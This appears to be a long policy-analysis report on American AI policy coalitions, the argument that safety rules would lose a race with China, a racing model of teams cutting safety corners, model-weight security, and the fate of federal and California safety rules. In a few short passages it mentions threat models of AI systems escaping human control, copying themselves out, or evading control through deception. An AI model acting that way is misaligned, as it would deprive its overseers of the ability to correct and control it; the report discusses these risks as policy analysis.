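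A bigger difficulty for AI is that its policy subsystem is new. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organizations working on three new issues in Switzerland: fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance. Organizations that shared policy core beliefs often disagreed about specific measures, and many worked with people outside their own camp. On antimicrobial resistance, for example, the five members of a camp that opposed market regulation reported 24 percent of their possible ties with the larger camp, whose members reported only 16 percent of the possible ties among themselves. The samples were small, with 22 to 47 organizations per issue, and the study did not include an older subsystem for comparison. But the findings make it risky to infer an alliance from similar opinions.

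*Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems* (Ingold, Fischer and Cairney, 2017), a study of fracking policy in Switzerland and Britain, found that people dealing with a new issue relied on former contacts more than on shared ideology or leadership. The early network in American AI policy fits that description. Robert Work, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny served together on the congressional commission, and staff moved between think tanks and government.

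New policy subsystems can take up to a decade to mature. *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic and Leifeld 2025) traces this process in Britain's debate over COVID-19, using 2,154 statements in three newspapers. At first most organizations searched for solutions together, while some industries defended their own interests. The organizations then split over which solutions worked best, and finally formed two rival coalitions. The study compared only two periods of a few weeks each, during an emergency that forced quick decisions, so its evidence for three distinct stages is weak.

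*Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2023) found that Germany's newspapers, its parliament and a government consultation gradually converged on similar AI issues between 2017 and 2019, a sign that a policy subsystem was forming. In the United States, *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) examined 130 public comments from 2021 and 2022 on technology that identifies people by their bodies or infers their behavior, and described a field without established coalitions. By 2026 participants could name their allies and opponents, but they had not formed two camps.

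### Five groups and what they believe

People in American AI policy fall into roughly five groups by their stated beliefs. Nobody has surveyed all of them to find out who works with whom, so some of the groups may not be coalitions in the strict sense.

| Group | What they see as the main problem | What they want from government | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials and China specialists | China could overtake the United States or use American technology against it | Chip controls, protection against theft and faster military use of AI | Jake Sullivan, John Moolenaar |
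| Industry and venture investors who want light rules | Regulation could slow growth | Few rules and one national standard | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| People worried about catastrophic risk | Humans could lose control of AI or criminals could misuse it | Mandatory tests and international means of slowing development | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signers of "Pacing the Frontier" |
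| Civil rights, labor and ethics groups | AI already causes discrimination, surveillance and job loss | Enforceable rights and limits on harmful uses | The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) |
| Conservative populists and child-safety groups | Technology companies harm workers, children and families | Age checks, liability for companies and freedom for states to regulate | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley |

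*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI warns that a misaligned superintelligence would "disempower and wipe out humanity" and calls for a global "off switch". Andreessen believes technology can solve every material problem and treats critics as Luddites or communists. DAIR wants to develop technology with marginalized communities and to reject harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. Manifestos show the differences clearly, but their writers probably hold sharper views than most people on their side. Dario Amodei, for instance, runs a frontier AI company and calls for mandatory tests, so he belongs partly to two groups.

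People worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination both want binding rules, but they disagree about which harms are urgent. Many in the second group think that warnings about superintelligence distract from injuries that AI already causes, and they reject the framing of AI as a race between countries. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, objects in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* to the idea that AI is inevitable and essential for American dominance. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is more conciliatory. It argues in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that good rules speed up adoption, so the country need not choose between safety and progress. Sullivan made much the same case to military officers in 2024.

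The populist and child-safety group is itself an alliance. Bannon worries mainly that AI will take entry-level jobs from young people. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants religious communities to have a say in questions that he thinks Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to settle. Tim Estes, the founder of a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that populists, pro-family conservatives and security conservatives together make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. Estes is a participant in the dispute and offered no survey to support the figure.

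### How chip controls joined people who disagree

Chip controls have supporters in at least three of the five groups. Moolenaar wants to protect the American lead. Amodei wants to give the government time to impose safety standards at home. Hawley, a critic of large technology companies, told Mitchell that beating China requires Washington to "constrain their ability to leverage our own technology". Bannon distrusts the companies more than he worries about any particular chip. He accused technology billionaires of telling Washington that it could safely give China's government a complete set of American AI technology.

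These men would struggle to write an AI law together. Amodei's company builds the kind of system that Bannon expects to destroy jobs, and Moolenaar wants American developers to win a race that many of Amodei's employees would like to slow down. But they can all support a ban on exports without settling these disagreements, because each can publicly cite "beating China" while keeping his own reasons.

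By the framework's definition, Amodei and Bannon share a preference for a policy measure but not a full set of policy core beliefs, and there is little evidence that they coordinated. Estes does describe an alliance among the populist, pro-family and security camps on the right, which all opposed the industry's supporters. Those camps' cooperation resembles the Swiss cases, in which organizations often worked together on measures without sharing a basic outlook.

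Security language made this agreement possible, but it did not determine the policy, since Sacks cited the same goal to justify selling chips. It also divided supporters of chip controls over domestic regulation. Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Yusuf Mahmood, AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute, wanted technology companies to be accountable but warned that too much regulation would make the United States lose to China.

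### What researchers have found about AI

Few scholars have applied the framework to American AI policy directly. A paper given at a conference in Bologna in August 2025 identified two coalitions during Biden's presidency. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal rules, "ethical regulationists" wanted strict ones, and the first group succeeded in keeping binding regulation limited. This division describes the dispute over domestic rules fairly well, but it is a poor guide to AI policy as a whole because it leaves no obvious place for the security officials who wrote the chip controls. Those officials imposed some of the strictest rules of the period on American companies, for reasons that had little to do with either libertarianism or ethics.

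Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why many early state AI laws won votes from both parties. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices responded. Sixty-five percent preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation rather than softer oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

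They also studied four laws in detail. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed requiring software used to assess defendants before trial to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem, so he dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the software. The bill then passed unanimously. The bail industry had helped draft it because the software threatened its business. In Colorado two years later, a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

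Jacobson and colleagues call this maneuver "subsystem shopping", which means moving an issue into the policy area that offers the least resistance. Framing AI as a race with China can serve this purpose in Congress, because the rivalry gives members of both parties a reason to act, while consumer protection and civil rights divide them.

The study by Jacobson and colleagues is good evidence of how sponsors avoided partisan fights over particular bills, but weaker evidence of how AI later became partisan. Only about 2 percent of legislators responded, Republicans were overrepresented, and all four laws predate ChatGPT. The study also covered only bills that passed, so it cannot show how often partisanship stopped one. The 2026 dispute on the right suggests that party is only one of the divisions over AI.

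Europe offers a contrast. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) used a computer program to code sentences by theme and group 326 papers into six clusters by emphasis. Organizations had sent the papers to the European Commission in 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. One cluster stressed fundamental rights, another the cost of compliance, and others medical safety, innovation and the design of oversight. Companies and business associations made up about 70 percent of the industry cluster, but every cluster included more than one kind of organization. Demands for specific duties and procedures matched the final law better than broad appeals to values or strategy did.

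None of the six clusters formed around rivalry with a foreign power, which separates the European debate from the American one. However, Lake did not include national security among the themes the program searched for, and the AI Act excludes military uses, so the thesis cannot show how much European organizations cared about China. Its main finding is also partly predetermined, since any law consists largely of duties and procedures. Lake treats the clusters as sets of similar documents rather than alliances, and does not claim that any of them caused the result.

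### Three predictions for AI

These predictions are inferences from the hypotheses that Weible and Nohrstedt list, which do not mention AI. The predictions also assume that the groups in American AI policy behave somewhat like coalitions in an older policy subsystem.

1. **Safety regulation.** Safety rules will depend on which coalition governs, not on how strongly officials speak about China. A coalition in office will adjust the details of its rules but keep their purpose, unless a shock, new learning or a bargain intervenes. States where another coalition governs will keep their own rules until Washington overrides them. Securitization theory predicts that such rules will lose ground under any government that accepts the race claim. A new administration that kept the talk of a race but restored binding safety rules would therefore support the coalition framework. An administration that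 reversed the purpose of its own rules without any of the four routes to change would count against it.

2. **International coordination.** Agreements with China will start with technical subjects on which specialists share methods and data, such as how to test a model or report an accident. Leaders may sign them while still calling each other rivals. Broader limits on AI will require a stalemate that hurts both governments and that neither can escape alone. Securitization theory predicts that softer language will come first, so the order of events is a way to tell the two apart. Broad limits that leaders agreed before specialists had found any common ground would count against the framework. This prediction is the least secure of the three, because policy subsystems usually have some authority that can make rules for everyone in them, and no authority governs both the United States and China.

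3. **Voice.** Access to decisions will shift when a different coalition takes office. Groups that lose access in Washington will turn to states, courts and the press, and will seek allies on particular measures without having to adopt those allies' reasons. Securitization theory expects access to depend instead on usefulness against China, under any government that accepts the threat. Child-safety groups are a good test, since their concerns have little to do with China. If they influence a White House that talks constantly about the race, without borrowing its language, the coalition framework explains their success better. If the same few companies dominate under every government, the framework's prediction fails, though securitization theory gains support only if those companies became dominant after the talk of a race began.

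## The argument that safety rules would lose the race

Ted Cruz, JD Vance and David Sacks have all argued that strict rules for American AI companies would help China. Marc Andreessen put the point most bluntly in an essay against AI safety regulation. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him, "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. The argument depends on four claims:

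1. China is racing the United States to build the most powerful AI.
2. A lead in AI is decisive, and the leader can keep it.
3. Safety rules slow the leader enough to matter.
4. A smaller lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of it.

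### Whether China is racing

There are good reasons to think China is in the race. Its government has treated AI as a strategic priority since 2017, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI. Chinese laboratories do a great deal of research on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. People who distrust Beijing's public statements say this research is better evidence of its intentions than anything officials say.

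Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned against race talk in 2018, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. In The Wire China that year, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing to AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. Officials were trying to spread existing AI through the economy, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that American companies were racing one another and using China to justify it.

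Chinese companies' habit of giving models away fits this view. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China commission that had proposed the AGI project, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A government that wanted a secret, decisive lead would probably not let companies publish their models. But publishing also helps Chinese developers stay close to the best American models, and a company that publishes while it is behind can stop once it is ahead.

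China therefore looks more like a fast follower than a rival racing to AGI. Supporters of the race argument can reply that a fast follower is still dangerous because it could overtake a leader that stopped. That is a good objection to a long American pause, but a weaker one to a rule that delays development by a few weeks, especially since a follower can copy methods that already work, which makes catching up easier than moving ahead.

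### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on, and put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

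Percentage comparisons make the gap between American and Chinese AI look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October, but it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in showing a small gap.

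Abiri relies mostly on figures of this kind. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. With a 1.7 percent lead, voters preferred the American answer roughly 53 times in 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But the best models were already close to the highest possible score, so the gap would have shrunk even if the leaders had kept improving at harder tasks.

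The size of America's AI lead over China depends on the test, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American government testing centers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it never took full control of the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

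The gap has also moved in both directions. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China was probably catching up. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Comparing public models may also understate the American lead, since the companies that warned Washington about encryption weaknesses in 2026 had found them with unreleased models.

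### Whether a lead lasts and decides anything

People who expect the American lead to last point to money and chips. Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chip controls preserve some of that difference, and customers who have built their products around an American model may find it costly to switch.

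Abiri replies that knowledge spreads too fast for money to hold it back. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only reason for the companies' progress.

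Both sides are partly right. American companies have much more compute, but this has not given them a lead of several years over Chinese companies, which have not caught up either. The United States seems to have a small lead, which it must keep working to maintain.

Whether a seven-month lead would be decisive depends mainly on whether there is an intelligence explosion, which could make it overwhelming. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an explosion may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI companies. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat some of the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. Without an explosion, a lead of several months would bring sales and some military advantage, but a rival would have the same capabilities within a year.

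*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the United States waited, China would catch up. To make its lead permanent, the United States would have to use it to stop China's program, probably by sabotage or force. Few officials who talk about winning have said whether they would do that.

### Whether safety rules slow the leader

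Opponents of regulation expect delays because compliance takes staff and compute, approval can hold up a release, and investors may prefer countries with fewer rules. Abiri quotes Sacks's January 2025 complaint that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

China already had binding rules. Since 2023, its developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. But Beijing had dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, which some scholars think was partly to help Chinese companies compete.

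The Baidu case shows that Chinese developers work under rules, but it also supports the fear of delay, because six months is nearly the whole American lead. Abiri's comparison with medicine raises the same concern. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and let the regulator charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, but an AI company that waited 9.9 months could lose its lead before the review ended.

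Abiri's other evidence that good rules speed up innovation is mixed. Firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator won approval 40 percent faster and later raised 6.6 times as much investment as other firms, but stronger firms were probably more likely to finish the program. IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but it was assessing its own project. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

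The cost of a rule depends on its design, and simple arithmetic shows how much:

- A 30-day test before each release moves the release schedule back by a month. The delay does not grow with each model if the company can train the next one while it waits.
- Tests that used 5 percent of American compute would reduce a ten-to-one advantage over China to 9.5 to one.
- A rule that slowed American research by 10 percent would cost about five weeks every year. If China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in about six years.

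Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they would help or hurt the United States. That is plausible for rules on testing and disclosure, but it would not be true of a long pause.

The argument from these figures also depends on China keeping its pace if America slowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that this is the assumption to examine. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they gain through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. In the same article,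 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says China relies on distillation because it is short of compute, with about a tenth as much as America.

The comparison is useful for a short delay but becomes less accurate as the delay grows, because Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries. Nobody has measured how much of their progress is borrowed, so nobody knows how much an American slowdown would shrink the gap.

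### Which harm is greater

The case for putting the lead over China ahead of safety rules is strongest if a Chinese victory would be both terrible and permanent. An authoritarian government with far better AI might coerce its neighbors and make its surveillance almost impossible to escape. A country might never recover from that, whereas it can repair a bad safety law or recover from many accidents.

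One reply is that rules on American companies can also weaken America's enemies. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, and to support weapons development. A rule that made such misuse harder would take a tool away from the countries America is meant to beat in the race.

But an attacker whom Claude refuses can download a Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on one such model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to write attack software. The American rule would still force attackers to use a weaker model for about as long as the American lead lasted, so people who value safeguards have some reason to want a lead as well.

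Loss of control over AI threatens whoever is ahead in the race as well. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. They also warn that racing could cause a war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

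In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to prevent its completion by force, and losing control of something that powerful would be catastrophic. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, but it matters much less to someone like Brad Smith of Microsoft, who would count a large market share as winning.

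### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry about haste into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

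Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, skimping on safety gains a team very little.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

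- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(n·e), or full safety (s = 1) if that number is greater than 1.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives s = 1, so both teams are completely safe and there is no disaster. An enmity of 1 gives s = 0.5 and a one-in-two chance of disaster. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much each team dreads the other's success.

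Describing a rival as an enemy is like raising e, the level of enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake puts e close to 1. If Andreessen meant that a Chinese victory would be worse than an AI disaster, his e would be above 1, a case the model leaves out. High enmity may be justified, because a hostile power's victory might be that bad. But it increases the risk of an AI disaster for both sides, and officials who exaggerate the threat add to that risk needlessly. Paul Scharre's 2019 warning about untested systems relies on the same mechanism.

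The result for e = 0.5 depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew which methods would lead to powerful AI. Companies now test their models constantly and watch one another's releases. The formulas for better-informed teams give these chances of disaster, again with two teams and μ = 1:

| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
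|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a weak team then has a reason to take risks and a leader with a close rival has a reason to hurry.

#### A rule for one team only

Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what would happen if a law bound only one team, but we can work it out from their assumptions. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, μ = 1 and e = 1, and a law holds the American team to full safety. The Chinese team can then win while cutting fewer corners, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, compared with 0.5 without the law.

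| Outcome | No rule | Full safety for the American team only |
|---|---|---|
| American team succeeds | 25% | 33% |
| Chinese team succeeds | 25% | 54% |
| Disaster | 50% | 12% |

The rule lowers the American team's chance of finishing first from 50 to 33 percent, as opponents of regulation predict. But the team's chance of finishing first without a disaster rises from 25 to 33 percent, so it is better off even though it considers a Chinese success as bad as a disaster.

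This depends on the Chinese team knowing about the rule and fearing a disaster as much as the American team does. If the Chinese team took no precautions, the American team would certainly lose and a disaster would certainly follow. Whether Chinese developers care about accidents is therefore at least as important as how fast they work. China's rules on generative AI, and Xi Jinping's call at a 2026 conference in Shanghai for strong oversight, suggest that its government does care, though neither shows how careful a Chinese laboratory would be when close to AGI.

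#### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about capabilities and outcomes, and how teams gradually react to each other. Their model also ends when the first team finishes, so the others cannot catch up, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It leaves out misuse, since the only danger comes from the winner's own mistakes. The percentages are useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts.

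In later models, the case for regulation is more conditional. The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) studied a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback or punishment. When the prize was close, developers who ignored safety tended to win at society's expense, and regulation could help. When the prize was far away, society gained from more risk-taking under some conditions, so the same rule could do harm. In a 2024 model by Keith Chan and colleagues, which Abiri cites, minimal regulation was never best for consumers, and strict regulation could be best when foreign competition was intense. The second finding contradicts the usual argument about China, but it concerns consumer welfare, not national security.

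### Protecting model weights from theft

The argument is hard to apply to a law requiring companies to protect their models' weights, because that safety rule would also protect the lead. Someone who copies the file that holds the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. A criminal could then remove its safeguards, and a rival government could save years of work. Rendall and colleagues add the stranger possibility that an AI system could escape human control and send out copies of itself.

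Strict security slows a company down. Engineers lose easy access to the models they are improving, and managers must vet staff and isolate computers. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into data centers. Rules against theft would slow American developers, but they would also make it harder for China to steal their models, so a rule that slows American developers doesn't always help China. Opponents of regulation have to compare how much a rule slows American developers with how it affects China.

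| Rule for American companies | Cost in speed | Likely effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights and research secrets | Moderate, because fewer staff have access | Slows it by making theft harder |
| Limit distillation | Small, mostly lost customers | Slows it if the limits work |
| Test models before release | Weeks, if testing overlaps with other work | Small |
| Require approval as slow as a drug review | Most of a year | Gives it time to catch up, but with less to copy |
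| Pause the training of new models | As long as the pause lasts | Gives it time to catch up, but with less to copy |

Companies have some reason to protect weights without a law, since theft hurts them too. But a company pays for all of its security, while much of the damage from a theft falls on the rest of the country. It also competes mainly with other American companies, some of which are only weeks behind, and it could lose customers to them if it alone slowed down to improve its security. A law that applied to all of them would remove that risk, and they would lose ground only to China, which is further behind.

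Security rules have limits. Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider the gain from distillation the most important to cut off, because it is large and relatively easy to prevent. A company cannot protect the weights of a model it has published. Strict secrecy can also make AI less safe, because independent researchers who cannot examine a model are less likely to find its faults before it is widely used.

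## What happened to safety regulation in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These were the first binding federal rules on frontier models, and Trump revoked them when he took office. In December 2026 no federal law required a company to test a model before releasing it, but federal staff had tested far more models under Trump than under Biden.

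Trump's repeal fits both explanations, because he accepted the race claim and brought a different coalition into office. Better evidence comes from the reasons people gave and from places where one explanation did not apply, such as California, where Democrats governed throughout.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10²⁶ in under twelve days.

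Until the government published guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. They did not have to achieve any particular result, so a company could release a model that had shown a strong ability to do these things. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but Biden left office before it issued a final rule.

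Biden used national security grounds to justify a safety rule. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so he needed an existing power to compel private companies, and he could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, only by tying the rule to national defense. His definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so he was also using the law to address the fear that AI itself might be the threat.

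The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". That passage did not mention China. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later he replaced it with *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which called for global leadership and for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order had told agencies to fight discrimination by AI systems and to consult labor unions, which made it easy for Republicans to attack. Partisanship and a general dislike of regulation are enough to explain the repeal, and the claim about an AI race added a respectable reason for something Trump had already promised.

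### California's two bills

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to be able to shut down any model they controlled.

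*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance to the bill from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that AI mattered too much to American competitiveness and national security for a state to regulate frontier models. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, worried more about losing companies than about China, and warned of risks to "California's place as the global hub of innovation".

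Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a threshold based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, while imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large ones. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention China, and he rejected the view that a state has no business regulating the national security implications of AI. A veto message contains only the reasons a governor wants to give in public, but the race with China would have been a convenient one. Lobbying by an industry that the state depends on explains the veto better than competition with China does.

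Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how the state should regulate frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Large developers must now publish the safety procedures they follow and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They may not punish employees who raise safety concerns, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Wiener had dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and broad liability, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

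The coalition framework explains this sequence well. Newsom changed his position after respected experts had studied the question and the two sides had moved closer together, and the framework counts both as routes to policy change. Securitization theory explains it less well, because California imposed binding rules against catastrophic accidents on most of the country's leading developers two months after the White House published a plan for winning the race. A defender of the theory could reply that governors are not responsible for the nation's survival, so the claim about China was never aimed at Newsom. The rules he signed were much weaker than the ones he vetoed, probably mostly because of the industry's lobbying.

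### Washington against the states

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Supporters of the ban argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China.

Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whom Tennessee law shields from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew her support because she thought it still left too many people unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

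Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and some other senators would probably have accepted a compromise. Even so, this was the race argument's clearest defeat. Many of the same senators favored tight chip controls on China, so they seem to have accepted that China was a threat but not that the states should give up their powers because of it. The winning side included Democrats, conservative populists and child-safety groups, an alliance that the coalition framework can describe but securitization theory cannot.

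Supporters failed again in late 2025 when they tried to add an override of state laws to the defense bill. Trump then signed his December order, in which he described a race with adversaries and argued that companies could win it only without cumbersome regulation. According to the White House text, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement under the heading of state laws "mandating deceptive conduct" by AI models. The concern behind that statement, which was unrelated to China, was that a state law against discrimination could force a model to give untruthful answers.

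Trump also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he needed courts, regulators or Congress to do that.

In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework recommending that Congress override state laws that burden AI development, create no new AI regulator, and let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children. The child-protection exception was a concession to the people who had defeated the ban the year before. The race argument was no less common in Washington, but the people making it had learned that they needed to offer concessions.

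### The institutes that dropped "safety"

Britain was the first to rename its testing body. On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

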